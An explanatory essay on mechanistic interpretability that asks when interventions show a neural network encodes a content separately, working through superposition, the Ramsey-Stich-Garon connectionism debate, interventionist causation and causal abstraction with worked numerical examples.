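# When an intervention shows that a neural network encodes a distinct content

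## What would it be for a network to encode one content separately?

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple elements that pass numbers to one another. Instead of writing out the program's steps, engineers run a training procedure that adjusts its internal numbers, over many examples, until its outputs are good enough. Anyone with access to the finished program can inspect every number in it, but nothing marks which numbers have to do with what. Interpretability research tries to work this out. A network might, for example, have the information that two shapes are the same and that they are red. One problem is to find an experiment that could show whether the network holds these as two items or as one state that carries both pieces of information.

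### Units, weights and activations

A neural network consists of units, or neurons, arranged in layers. A unit takes the numbers coming from the previous layer, multiplies each by the strength, or weight, of the connection it arrived on, and adds up the results. It then usually applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the unit's activation. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input, while the activations vary with the input.

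*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small network, in one part of which two input numbers feed two units. The first unit has weights 1 and −1, so after ReLU its activation is the first input minus the second, or zero if that is negative. The second unit has weights −1 and 1, so it subtracts the first input from the second instead. The inputs 5 and 2 produce activations 3 and 0; the inputs 2 and 5 produce 0 and 3; the inputs 4 and 4 produce 0 and 0. Later units add the two activations, and the sum is zero exactly when the inputs are equal.

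The pair (3, 0) is an activation vector, the list of a layer's activations on one input. For a layer with two units, this vector is a point on a plane, with the first activation as its horizontal position and the second as its vertical position. Similarly, a layer with a thousand units has a thousand-dimensional activation space. A direction in activation space is a fixed proportion in which activations can change together. For example, moving in the direction (1, 1) raises both activations equally. A subspace is a line, plane or higher-dimensional flat region through the origin. Each unit's axis is a subspace, and so is the diagonal line along (1, 1).

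The diagonal is the direction that matters in this example. When the first unit's activation is 0, the inputs could be equal or the second could be larger, and the second unit has the same ambiguity with the inputs reversed. Neither unit alone is enough to determine whether the inputs are the same, but their sum is, and it measures how far the point lies along the diagonal.

### Contents and vehicles

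Philosophers distinguish a representation's content from its vehicle. The content is what an internal state represents, here that two inputs are the same. The vehicle is the physical or mathematical item that carries the content, here the position along the diagonal. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, complain that researchers use "feature" for both. Sometimes it means a neuron or a direction in activation space, and sometimes it means a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge.

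The distinction between a content and its vehicle matters because experimenters can intervene directly only on vehicles. As Harding puts it in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the vehicle is what interacts with the rest of the system. "The shapes are the same" and "the shapes are red" are different contents, but a network might carry both in a single state that changes only as a whole. A content is individually encoded when it has its own vehicle, which can change while the other contents stay as they are.

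A content may also be active or merely stored. It is active when the network's current activations carry it, and stored when the weights would let the network produce or use it given a suitable input. For example, a language model partway through a recipe has weights that would let it complete a sentence about the capital of France, even though its current activations may carry nothing about France.

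The classic statement about storage comes from Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*. In the networks they describe, a pattern of activity that is not active does not exist anywhere. The weights allow the network to re-create it, but each weight helps to store many patterns, and so there is no particular place to point to for any one of them. Hinton and colleagues saw a benefit in this. Store the fact that chimpanzees like onions, and the changed weights will also shift what the network does with gorillas, because the two animals have similar patterns of activity. For unrelated items the many small changes mostly cancel out. So a stored fact can be nearly independent of some facts and closely bound up with others, even though the same weights serve them all. (The philosophers Ramsey, Stich and Garon took storage of this kind as grounds for doubting that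 such networks have beliefs in the ordinary sense.)

### Superposition

A network uses superposition when it stores several contents in the same units or weights. The thesis *Distributed Representation* treats superposition as the essence of distributed representation, in which a single point in the space of possible states stands for many contents at once. If every unit and weight serves many contents, we may wonder whether there is any fact about where a particular content is stored.

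In some cases, two contents share units and are still clearly separable. Suppose a network has two units whose activations may be negative, and that the content "same" adds (1, 1) to the activation vector while "red" adds (−1, 1). Same shapes that are not red give (1, 1), red shapes that differ give (−1, 1), and shapes that are both give (0, 2). Each unit responds to both contents, so researchers call the units polysemantic. But the two directions are at right angles, so an experimenter can add or remove (1, 1) without changing the position along the "red" direction. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* by rotating a code in which each content has its own unit. After the rotation, every unit responds to both contents, but no information is lost. They reserve the word "superposition" for directions that are not at right angles, so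 they would not apply it to this case, although the broader usage does cover it.

Overlap is harder to deal with. A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so a network that represents more contents than that must let some of their directions overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that training can produce such arrangements. They trained small ReLU networks to pass five properties of the input through a two-dimensional layer and then reconstruct them. When the properties were often present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each property was absent from 80 percent of inputs, the network kept four, in pairs pointing opposite ways. At 90 percent, it kept all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Rare properties seldom occur together,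 so interference between them seldom causes errors, and ReLU can filter out some of the interference that remains. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

An example from Shi and colleagues illustrates how overlap between directions affects separate change. Three contents each have a direction of length one in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another. A content's reading is how far the activation vector extends along its direction, with negative results counted as zero. If one content is present alone, its reading is 1 and the other two are −½, which count as zero, so all three readings are correct. If all three are present equally, the directions cancel and the vector is the same as when none is present, so no method of reading could tell the two cases apart.

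Suppose an experimenter starts with only the second content present and adds the first content's direction, wanting to insert the first content and change nothing else. The reading for the first rises to ½, but the reading for the second falls from 1 to ½. If the two contents lie on a single line, with one pushing the activation up by 1 and the other pushing it down by 1, inserting the first while the second is present brings the activation to zero, which reads as neither.

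This problem can be less severe in a large layer. Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and where two directions barely overlap, moving along one barely disturbs the reading of the other. A content can then have a location, given by a direction rather than by a unit, though that location is somewhat imprecise. Any test for separate encoding needs a limit on how much disturbance is tolerable.

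### Readable, used, changeable by itself

People who say that a network "represents" something may mean quite different things. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish between what information a state carries, whether its format makes that information easy to use, and whether the system actually uses it. For separate encoding, it helps to distinguish the claims that a content can be read out, that the network uses it, and that it can be changed without changing other contents.

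Researchers usually show that a content can be read out by training a probe, a classifier that predicts a property of the input from the network's activations. In the equality network above, the first activation minus the second equals the first input minus the second, so a probe could predict without error which input is larger. But the network doesn't use this information. Later units weight the two activations equally, so they receive only the sum, and replacing the activations (3, 0) with (0, 3) changes nothing downstream. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but that gives no reason to think that the pond represents the word.

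A failed probe doesn't show that the content is missing, either. Shi and colleagues calculate that, for the two contents on a single line, the best linear probe accounts for half of the variation in each content, however rare the contents are. By their formula, a reader that applies ReLU accounts for about 95 percent if each content is present on one input in twenty, independently of the other.

To find out whether the network uses a content, one has to intervene by changing something inside the network and observing the effect on its output. The simplest intervention is ablation, which switches units off. If the first unit of the equality network is set to zero when the inputs are 5 and 2, the activations go from (3, 0) to (0, 0), and the rest of the network proceeds as if the inputs were equal. The same ablation does nothing when the inputs are 2 and 5, so the ablated network's output,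 unlike the intact network's, depends on which input is larger. The experiment shows that the unit affects the output, but it gives a poor idea of which content the unit was carrying. Millière and Buckner see this as a general limitation of ablation where contents are spread over many units.

A content can be readable and used without being changeable by itself. In the single-line example, if one later unit responds to positive activations and another to negative ones, both contents affect what the network does. But the one activation can't carry both, so inserting one content removes the other if it is present. A content can also be changeable by itself without being used. In the two-unit example, "red" would keep its own perpendicular direction even if nothing later in the network responded to it. To show that a content is individually encoded in a sense that matters to what the network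 does, an intervention must therefore change that content, leave the others unchanged, and have an effect downstream.

Switching off whole units often fails to isolate a single content. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) observe in *Causal Abstraction* that simply fixing a unit's value cannot isolate a quantity spread over overlapping sets of units. The experimenter first has to find the direction or subspace that encodes the content, and then change the activations only there.

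### The proposal and the objection

Under the interventionist proposal, a content counts as individually encoded when some intervention changes it, leaves the other contents alone, and alters the network's later processing as a change in that content should. Geiger, Harding and Icard provide a framework for testing such claims. An experimenter writes down a simple algorithm and checks whether interventions on the network have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the algorithm. These are often interchange interventions, which give one part of the network the value it would have had on a different input. The framework also requires, roughly, that one intervention can be made without disturbing the results of another.

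The objection is that an experimenter with enough freedom in how to divide up the activations may find whatever contents the algorithm uses. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that with no restriction on this division, any network can be matched to any algorithm, under assumptions they consider reasonable. In one of their experiments, untrained language models with random weights matched the algorithm perfectly.

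## Why is separate encoding tied to separate causal effect?

The interventionist proposal makes causal effect part of what it is for a network to hold a content separately. Philosophers linked separateness to causation in this way decades ago, when they debated whether a network that stores everything in the same weights could have beliefs.

### Beliefs at work and beliefs lying idle

The dispute began with Ramsey, Stich and Garon's *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990). Connectionism is the study of neural networks as models of the mind, and folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they believe and want. Eliminativism about beliefs is the view that beliefs don't exist. Ramsey and colleagues argue that if networks of a certain kind give the right account of human memory, then eliminativism is right too, but they take no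 side on whether the networks do.

The argument relies on a claim by Ramsey and colleagues that folk psychology treats beliefs as "functionally discrete" states that have content and help to cause other beliefs and behavior. If beliefs are functionally discrete, a person can gain or lose them one at a time. For example, Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

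The other part concerns what a belief does on a particular occasion. In their example, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. Either belief, with some background knowledge, would let him infer that the butler is lying. People assume there is a fact about which one he used. Perhaps he used only the belief about the train, and the belief about the hotel, which he has held for a long time, had no effect on his inference.

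So a separate belief can have an effect while related beliefs have none. If two supposed beliefs always appeared, disappeared and had their effects together, it would be hard to say why they were two states rather than one state with a complicated content.

The one-at-a-time requirement for separate encoding has to allow for changes in contents that depend on the one the experimenter changed. For example, Egan (1995) points out in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* that someone who forgets that he has unplugged the phone also forgets that he has unplugged something and that nobody can reach him by phone.

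Many older models of memory easily meet the requirement. In a semantic network, each proposition has its own node, with labeled links to the concepts it involves. A modeler can delete one node without changing the rest, and a search of the network may finish without activating the node for "cats have paws".

### Sixteen propositions in one set of weights

For contrast, Ramsey and colleagues built a neural network called Network A. It has 16 input units, four units in a middle or "hidden" layer, and one output unit. They gave each of 16 short sentences a 16-digit code of ones and zeros, with eight digits for the animal and eight for the property. "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111, and "Dogs have paws" is 11000011 00110011. Ten of the sentences are true, such as "Fish have gills", and six are false, such as "Cats have gills". They trained the network until its output was above 0.9 for every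 true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one.

Network A has 68 weights if every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. It also has five biases, constants added to the sums of the hidden and output units. The same network processes all sixteen sentences. Many weights, biases and hidden units help compute each answer, and any one weight helps with many sentences. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that no distinct part of the network represents any particular proposition. They think it "simply makes no sense" to ask whether the representation of one proposition played a causal role in a given computation.

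They then trained Network B in the same way on the same sixteen sentences plus "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, one could identify the part that was added. But the weights of Networks A and B differ in many places, and none of these differences corresponds to the extra proposition. Ramsey and colleagues add that A and B both store the information that dogs have fur, as would any number of similar networks, but that these networks share no feature at the level of units and weights that could appear in a psychological law.

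The comparison between A and B is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the two networks were trained separately and nobody changed an individual proposition inside either one. Scattered differences between their weights also don't rule out a separate vehicle. If a network stored the seventeenth proposition along one slanted direction in the space of possible weights, adding it would still change every weight.

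Another result from Ramsey and colleagues fits less well with fully separate storage. Network A accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", though neither was in its training set. They report this to show that such networks can generalize, but generalization also means that the answers depend on one another. "Dogs have fur" and "Dogs have paws" share six of their eight active inputs, so training on one will tend to shift the answer to the other, much as Hinton and colleagues described for chimpanzees and gorillas.

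Ramsey and colleagues also consider the reply that each proposition has a vehicle that is hard to see. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across distant memory addresses, yet someone who knew the system well enough could erase that sentence without changing the others. They concede that they have no argument that a network could not contain a covert encoding of this sort, and that discovering one would seriously undermine their case. Until one is found, they think the burden of argument is on the critic.

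One candidate for the covert encoding is the pattern of activation in the hidden layer. When the input is "Dogs have fur", the four hidden units of Network A take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and each of the other sentences has its own point in this four-dimensional space. Ramsey and colleagues reject this candidate because beliefs last. A person may have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it, but a network has only one activation pattern at a time, and it has the pattern for a given sentence only when that sentence is its input.

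Ramsey and colleagues also object to identifying a stored content with a lasting disposition to produce the pattern. They see no way to make sense of the claim that one such disposition helped to produce a given answer while another stayed idle, because all of these dispositions rest on the same weights. Their point about activation patterns is a good one about stored contents, but it leaves open whether contents that are active at the same moment could have separate vehicles in the same units.

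### Can contents that share their parts act separately?

Ramsey and colleagues argue that because no discrete part of the network represents a given proposition, its representation can't plausibly play a causal role. Egan objects that this follows only if a representation has to be a discrete, identifiable part in order to be a cause, and she finds no argument for that assumption. She draws a comparison with the gene for sickle-cell anemia. The laws of biochemistry probably don't single out the complex biochemical structure that realizes the gene, but geneticists still say that the gene causes the disease.

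Egan's objection shows that the conclusion doesn't follow, but not that any proposition in Network A has an effect of its own. To show that, someone would have to supply a contrast for a proposition in a network like the one in the genetic case, where investigators can compare people who have the gene with people who lack it.

Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, offered a network as a counterexample to a principle they thought Ramsey and colleagues relied on. According to that principle, when the nodes and connections that encode one representation are causally active, every other representation they encode is active too. Egan describes the network as very simple and says that a single representation in it, though distributed, can come and go without the others.

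An invented case shows how such a principle can fail. Suppose a network has four inputs and one output unit, which multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results. Three sentences have the codes (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, 1, −1, −1). An output of 1 means "true", and 0 means that the network has nothing stored. To store a sentence, we add a quarter of its code to the weights. Storing all three gives the weights ¾, ¼, ¼ and −¼, and each sentence then produces an output of 1.

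To delete the second sentence, we subtract a quarter of its code. The weights become ½, ½, 0 and 0. The second sentence now produces 0, and the other two still produce 1. The deletion changes all four weights but only one answer.

The same arithmetic shows one sense in which a stored sentence can be idle even while the connections that store it are active. Before the deletion, when the first sentence comes in, signals pass through all four weights. The second sentence's share of those weights is ¼, −¼, ¼ and −¼, so it contributes ¼ − ¼ + ¼ − ¼, or zero, to the output, and storing it there makes no difference to the answer.

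This works perfectly only because the three codes are at right angles. If two of them agreed in three places out of four, each stored sentence would contribute half as much to the other's answer as to its own, and deleting one would disturb the other. The codes in Network A overlap heavily, so the invented case is not a model of that network. It is a counterexample to the general inference from shared weights to shared causal role.

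Ramsey replied that Forster and Saidel's model needs features that are both causally discrete and truly distributed, and he argued that it has none. A critic could make a similar complaint about the invented case. Each weight serves all three sentences, so the weights are distributed but not discrete. The three patterns across the weights are discrete, since we can add or subtract each one alone. But a change of coordinates would turn each pattern into a single number, so the critic might say the patterns are really a local code.

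How much force this has depends on what "distributed" means. If a distributed representation is one spread over parts that also serve other representations, then the patterns qualify, and a content can be both distributed and discrete. "Distributed" could also mean that no redescription would separate the contents. On that definition nothing could be both, but the original argument would then have to show that Network A is distributed in this stronger sense. A look at its tangled weights can't show that, as Ramsey and colleagues admit when they discuss covert encodings. (Ramsey was more inclined to agree with Forster and Saidel about whether such networks have anything lawlike in common, and he revised the earlier claim.)

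### Which belief did the work?

The philosopher Andy Clark tried to assign causal roles to beliefs without finding a separate vehicle for each. He proposed that a belief caused an action if the agent would not have acted without it. For example, someone sees a car crash and dials 999, the British emergency number. She wouldn't have called if she hadn't believed there was a crash, but she would have called even if she hadn't believed that cats have fur. By Clark's test, only the belief about the crash caused the call, no matter how thoroughly the two beliefs are mixed together in her memory.

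Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, replied with the case of Clouseau. Suppose that Clouseau inferred that the butler was lying from his belief about the train, while his belief about the hotel stayed idle. The belief about the train caused his conclusion, even though without it he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. Stich adds that such cases are ordinary, since people often have several beliefs that would each lead them to the same conclusion.

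James Woodward's interventionism, the philosophical theory of causation behind the proposal for neural networks, also defines causes by what would happen if things were different, but only if they were changed in a particular way. As Geiger and colleagues summarize it, explaining an outcome means finding what makes a difference to it, which lets one answer "what if things had been different?" questions and, at least in principle, control the outcome. Roughly, one variable causes another if manipulating the first would change the second. The manipulation must be surgical, so that it doesn't also affect the outcome by some other route, and the experimenter may hold other variables fixed during the test.

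Holding other variables fixed lets us identify which belief led Clouseau to his inference. One variable represents whether he is using his belief about the train, and another whether he is using his belief about the hotel. He draws the inference if he is using at least one of them. Suppose he is using only the belief about the train. If we remove it and hold nothing else fixed, he uses the belief about the hotel instead, as in Stich's example, and still draws the inference. If we remove it and hold the other variable at its actual value, so that he still isn't using the belief about the hotel, he doesn't draw the inference.

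The result is different when Clouseau uses both beliefs. If the belief about the hotel is held in its actual state, which is now "in use", he still makes the inference after the belief about the train is removed. He fails to make it only when both beliefs are removed. The test therefore distinguishes a backup from a second active cause, which Clark's simpler question can't do.

However, the test requires an experimenter to be able to change one belief while holding the other fixed, which philosophers call independent fixability. Ramsey and colleagues say Network A has no variables that can be set separately in this way, so interventionism does not by itself refute them. It does replace a question they say makes no sense with one that has an answer: are there states of the network that someone could change one at a time, and do those changes have different effects?

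Even then, the kind of change the experimenter makes matters. An experimenter might look for a change to Network A that reverses its answer to "Cats have fur" and leaves the other fifteen answers alone. Such a change may well exist, because the network has 73 adjustable numbers and only sixteen answers. But retraining the network on the reversed answer could also have produced it. Finding the change would therefore show that someone can make the network treat this proposition separately, not that the network already had a separate vehicle for it.

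Woodward's account allows causes to be large or distributed. *Population-Level Representations and Computations Afford Causal Explanations*, the abstract of a 2026 conference talk, applies it to the brain, where many cortical neurons respond to mixtures of task features, which makes it hard to assign each neuron its own function. The speaker argues that the state of the whole population can still be a cause, because the interventionist criteria are the same at every level of description. The population-level variable meets them if one can change it independently and the system's behavior then changes accordingly.

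The speaker argues that population-level variables do more than redescribe what individual neurons are doing, because experimenters can change these variables precisely and independently to alter specific properties of the computation. Some of these variables also stay the same across animals and across changes in the neural population. If that is right, Networks A and B may have something in common at a higher level even though their individual weights share no pattern.

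### Why reading a content is not enough

As the equality network showed, a probe can decode information that the network never uses, since an internal state can correlate with a property of the input simply because the input affects it. A probe's success is still some evidence that other systems could decode the information too. Geiger and colleagues note that neuroscientists reason that if a linear method can decode some information, a downstream system could probably do so easily. But this heuristic doesn't establish that the network's later units actually use the information. The experimenter fits the probe's weights to a chosen property, while the later units may have quite different weights and respond to something else.

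In Network A, each of the sixteen sentences produces its own point in the hidden layer, so a flexible enough probe could name the sentence without error, if only by memorizing the sixteen points. It could do so even though the output unit only has to separate true sentences from false ones, so its success would not show that the network has sixteen vehicles with separate effects. Researchers can use control tasks to estimate how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own learning, but these tasks also concern what a probe can read from the hidden layer rather than what the network uses.

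### Three conditions on representation

Geiger and colleagues summarize three conditions from Harding for saying that a vehicle represents a property in the context of a task. The vehicle must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform the task, and the vehicle must be able to misrepresent the property. The last condition distinguishes representation from mere correlation.

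They apply the conditions to a task with two pairs of items, say two shapes and two faces. The task is to decide whether the items match in both pairs or differ in both. One way is to check whether the shapes match, check whether the faces match, and compare the results. Geiger and colleagues' small network has two units for the shapes, which make up the equality network described earlier, and two more of the same kind for the faces.

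If a smile has the input value 1 and a frown 0, two smiling faces give the face units the activations (0, 0), and a smile followed by a frown gives (1, 0). The proposed vehicle is the joint state of these two units, and the proposed content is that the faces have the same expression. (This takes for granted that the inputs already stand for shapes and faces, and the output for "yes" or "no".)

The vehicle meets the information condition because, in normal runs, the two activations are equal exactly when the faces match. It meets the use condition because later units depend on these activations to compute the right answer. The vehicle can also misrepresent. When the shapes match and both faces are smiling, the right answer is "yes". If an experimenter then sets the face units to (1, 0), they represent a difference that isn't there, and the network wrongly answers "no".

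Intervention improves the test of each condition. In the test for information, it can separate properties that happen to occur together. Suppose the faces match exactly when the shapes match in all the recorded examples. A probe reading the shape units could then predict whether the faces match just as well as one reading the face units. But if the experimenter changes one face and leaves the shapes alone, only the face units respond.

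To test for use, the experimenter changes the face units, holds the shape units fixed, and observes the output. An interchange intervention does this by replacing the face units' activations with those from another input, for example one with a smile and a frown. If the output changes just as it would if the faces really differed, that is evidence that later processing uses the information about the faces. An arbitrary disturbance might also change the output, but we would have no reason to expect that particular change.

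To find misrepresentation in an intact network, an observer would have to wait for it to make mistakes, and a wrong answer alone doesn't show which internal state was at fault. An intervention creates a false state at a known place, so we can use the proposed content to predict the resulting error. If the network falsely registers a difference between matching faces, its answer should change from "yes" to "no" when the shapes match, and from "no" to "yes" when the shapes differ, because both pairs then register as different. If the face units merely carried an instruction to answer "no", the same intervention would produce "no" in both cases.

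## How does causal abstraction compare a network with a hypothesis?

The test for misrepresentation used an informal description of the task to predict how false information in the face units would change the network's answer. Causal abstraction makes such descriptions precise. The experimenter treats the description as a simple causal model and the network as a very detailed one, then compares the effects of interventions on the two.

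### The hypothesis as a causal model

A causal model M = (V, F) has a set of variables, V, each with a range of possible values, and a set of functions, F. Each function computes one variable's value from the values of others. The models in this section have no loops, so we can run one by setting its inputs and computing the other variables in order.

Geiger and colleagues write the hypothesis about the two pairs as a model with seven variables. A1 and A2 are the items in the first pair, A3 and A4 are the items in the second, and each is 0 or 1. B1 is 1 if A1 equals A2 and 0 otherwise, and B2 is defined the same way for A3 and A4. The output, C, is 1 ("yes") if B1 equals B2 and 0 ("no") otherwise. Psychologists have used this task, called hierarchical equality, to test abstract thought because it requires comparing relations. Humans and chimpanzees can do it, but pigeons have not shown that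 they can.

A hard intervention replaces a variable's function with a constant. If we hold B2 at 1, it no longer depends on A3 and A4, but C still depends on B1 and B2 as before. We write Run(M, i) for the values that all variables take when model M runs under intervention i.

An interchange intervention is a hard intervention whose constants come from another run of the same model. The Stanford AI Lab illustrates it with an algorithm that adds two numbers and then adds a third. On the base input 1, 3, 5, the intermediate sum is 4 and the total is 9. On the source input 4, 5, 6, the intermediate sum is 9 and the total is 15. If we run the algorithm on the base input but give the intermediate sum its source value, the total is 9 + 5, or 14.

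Suppose we think one hidden unit in a trained network carries the intermediate sum. If it does, copying that unit's activation from the source run into the base run should make the network output 14 too. That would be better evidence than an output of 9 or 15, because 14 isn't the right answer to either input. The network can only produce 14 by combining the first two numbers of one input with the third number of the other.

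### A network built to carry out the algorithm

Geiger and colleagues built their small network for this task by hand. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output unit. The four units already described form the first hidden layer. H1 and H2 are the units for the first pair, and H3 and H4 are those for the second. Their sums are d1 = H1 + H2 and d2 = H3 + H4. If every input is 0 or 1, each sum is 0 when its pair matches and 1 when it doesn't.

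The next four units apply ReLU to d1 − d2, d2 − d1, d1 and d2. The output unit gives these the weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99. At most one of the two differences is above zero, so together they contribute the size of the gap between d1 and d2. The output is therefore

Y = ReLU(|d1 − d2| − 0.99 × d1 − 0.99 × d2).

An output of 0 means "yes", and anything above 0 means "no".

| First pair | Second pair | Sum before ReLU | Output | Answer |
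|---|---|---|---|---|
| same (d1 = 0) | same (d2 = 0) | 0 | 0 | yes |
| different (d1 = 1) | different (d2 = 1) | −1.98 | 0 | yes |
| different (d1 = 1) | same (d2 = 0) | 0.01 | 0.01 | no |
| same (d1 = 0) | different (d2 = 1) | 0.01 | 0.01 | no |

The negative weights are needed when the inputs can take values other than those in the rows, where |d1 − d2| alone would separate "yes" from "no". For example, in the pairs (3, 0) and (1, 0), the numbers in each pair differ, but |d1 − d2| is 2. Subtracting 0.99 × 4 makes the sum negative, so the network correctly answers "yes". With weights of exactly −1, the "no" rows would also give 0, so the weights have to be slightly closer to zero.

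In the base input, (1, 0, 1, 0), both pairs differ, so the output is 0, or "yes". In the source input, (1, 1, 1, 1), both pairs match, and the answer is also "yes". We then run the network on the base, but set H1 and H2 to their activations from the source, which are both 0. This makes d1 equal 0 while d2 stays at 1, and the output becomes 0.01, or "no".

The algorithm predicts that C becomes "no", because B1 gets its source value, "same", while B2 keeps its base value, "different". As in the addition example, the network gives an answer that it doesn't give for either input alone.

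We can work out the other cases without running them. The later layers receive the first pair only as d1 and the second only as d2. Whichever pair of units we exchange, the network ends up in one of the four rows of the table, and the algorithm's answer matches the network's in every row. Geiger and colleagues use a larger version of the network, with three shapes and two input units for each item. It has 81 possible inputs, which make 6,561 combinations of a base with one source and 531,441 of a base with two. They supply code that verifies the match.

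### Two routes to the same result

To state the general condition, let L be the low-level model (the network) and H the high-level model (the algorithm). We need two translations. One, τ, turns a state of the network into a state of the algorithm. The other, ω, turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. H is an exact transformation of L if, for every intervention i in the set under study,

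τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i)).

On the left, we intervene on the network, let it run, and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention, perform it on the algorithm, and let the algorithm run. Both routes have to end in the same state. In the example, on the left we set H1 and H2 to (0, 0), get an output of 0.01, and translate that as "no". On the right, we set B1 to "same" and get "no" directly.

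Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, introduced this condition for models that include chance, so their version compares probability distributions. They use the history of research on cholesterol and heart disease to show how it can fail. Some experiments found that raising total cholesterol increased heart disease, while others found a decrease. Their explanation is that total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which is bad for the heart, and HDL, which is good for it. One diet might raise LDL by ten units and another HDL by ten. Both diets translate as "raise total cholesterol by ten", but they have opposite effects, so no single high-level prediction can match both.

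They also require ω to preserve the way interventions build on one another. Suppose the high-level variable is the sum of two low-level variables, and the first of these has the value 1. If we set the second to 0, the sum is 1. If we then set the first to 0 as well, the sum is 0. At the low level, the new intervention adds to the earlier one without undoing it, but the corresponding high-level interventions, "set the sum to 1" and "set the sum to 0", are incompatible. Reasoning about combined interventions would then go wrong even if the prediction for each intervention were correct.

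*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) shows that an exact transformation can hold between models that differ in important ways. In one example, X2 copies X1 in the first model, but the two variables are independent in the second. Suppose the only interventions allowed on the second model set both variables to the same value, and we translate each of these into an intervention on X1 alone in the first model. The results always match, although X1 causes X2 only in the first model. To detect this difference, an experimenter would have to set the variables to different values.

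Beckers and Halpern trace the problem to the free choice of ω, so in their stricter definition τ determines ω. A low-level intervention corresponds to a high-level one only if τ maps the low-level states it allows to exactly the states that the high-level intervention allows. In the example, the two models describe their states in the same terms, so setting X1 in one can correspond only to setting X1 in the other, and the match fails. Beckers and Halpern also define strong abstraction, in which every possible high-level intervention must have a low-level counterpart.

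### Grouping the parts of a network

Researchers usually want to say which parts of the network correspond to each variable in the algorithm. Constructive abstraction includes this correspondence in its definition. It divides the low-level variables into non-overlapping groups, one group Π_X for each high-level variable X, perhaps with some variables left over. For each group, a map π_X takes the values of the group to values of X. Together these maps form τ, and an intervention that sets the group Π_X to the values z translates to one that sets X to π_X(z). H is a constructive abstraction of L if H is an exact transformation of L under these translations.

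In the hand-built network, the group for B1 is {H1, H2}, and its map gives 1 if the two activations are equal and 0 otherwise. The group for B2 is {H3, H4}, with the same kind of map. C corresponds to the output unit, and its map gives 1 if the output is 0 or less. The second hidden layer corresponds to nothing in the algorithm. To build the algorithm from the network, one can ignore that layer, merge H1 with H2 and H3 with H4, and merge the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) into the single value "different".

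Changing H1 alone has no counterpart in the algorithm, because each group changes only as a whole. Geiger and colleagues also limit the interventions to values that arise when the network processes some input. Without this limit, someone could force both H1 and H2 to 1, even though no input makes both of them positive. The map would then give "same", because the two activations are equal, but d1 would be 2 and the later units would treat the pair as different. Interchange interventions on whole groups meet this limit automatically, because they copy the values from a real run.

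Requiring that groups not overlap is a serious limitation for networks that use superposition. Beckers and Halpern give an example from physics in which two high-level quantities share a part but can still be changed one at a time. The low-level variables are an object's velocity, height and mass. The high-level variables are its kinetic energy, which depends on mass and velocity, and its potential energy, which depends on mass and height. Setting the mass alone has no definite high-level counterpart, because its effect on each energy depends on the other variables. But the high-level model is still an abstraction, in a weaker sense, if we allow only interventions that set all three low-level variables together. These can change the kinetic energy and leave the potential energy alone, for example by changing the velocity while keeping the height and mass at their old values.

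Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, given a few minor technical conditions, strong abstractions are always constructive, meaning that each high-level variable corresponds to a separate group of low-level variables. In a discussion of *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, John Wentworth offered a tentative counterexample, in which the low-level model scrambles some of the variables and records their order in another variable. Unscrambling any of them requires that record, so each of their groups would have to include it, and the groups would overlap. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) also presents strong abstractions that are not constructive. The conjecture's conditions were never fully specified, but the examples suggest that separate groups are a convenience rather than a requirement of abstraction.

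Geiger, Lu and colleagues applied the constructive version to neural networks in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), with the units as the low-level variables. Their later work relaxes the requirement about groups by letting an experimenter first re-describe the activations in new coordinates, which a computer can learn, and then group those instead of the units.

### Scoring a partial match

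The hand-built network matches its algorithm exactly because Geiger and colleagues designed it to. A trained network usually doesn't, so researchers measure how close the match is, using approximate abstraction. They choose a way to compare two high-level states, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic such as the average. The statistic summarizes how well the two sides of the equation agree across the interventions.

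Geiger and colleagues give an example with addition. The low-level model adds whole numbers, and the high-level model adds only multiples of ten. The translation between them rounds each number down to a multiple of ten. For 7 and 6, the low-level sum is 13, which rounds down to 10, but the high-level model adds 0 and 0 and gets 0. The models disagree by ten whenever the last digits add up to ten or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. The average error is therefore 4.5. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern had earlier proposed a measure that uses the largest error, which here would be ten. The choice matters because the average error can be low even when the match always fails on a small set of interventions.

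Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is a simple version of the average. It is the share of interchange interventions after which the network's output, once translated, equals the algorithm's output. In symbols, with interventions i drawn from a chosen distribution,

IIA = the average over i of [1 if output(L, i) translates to output(H, ω(i)), otherwise 0].

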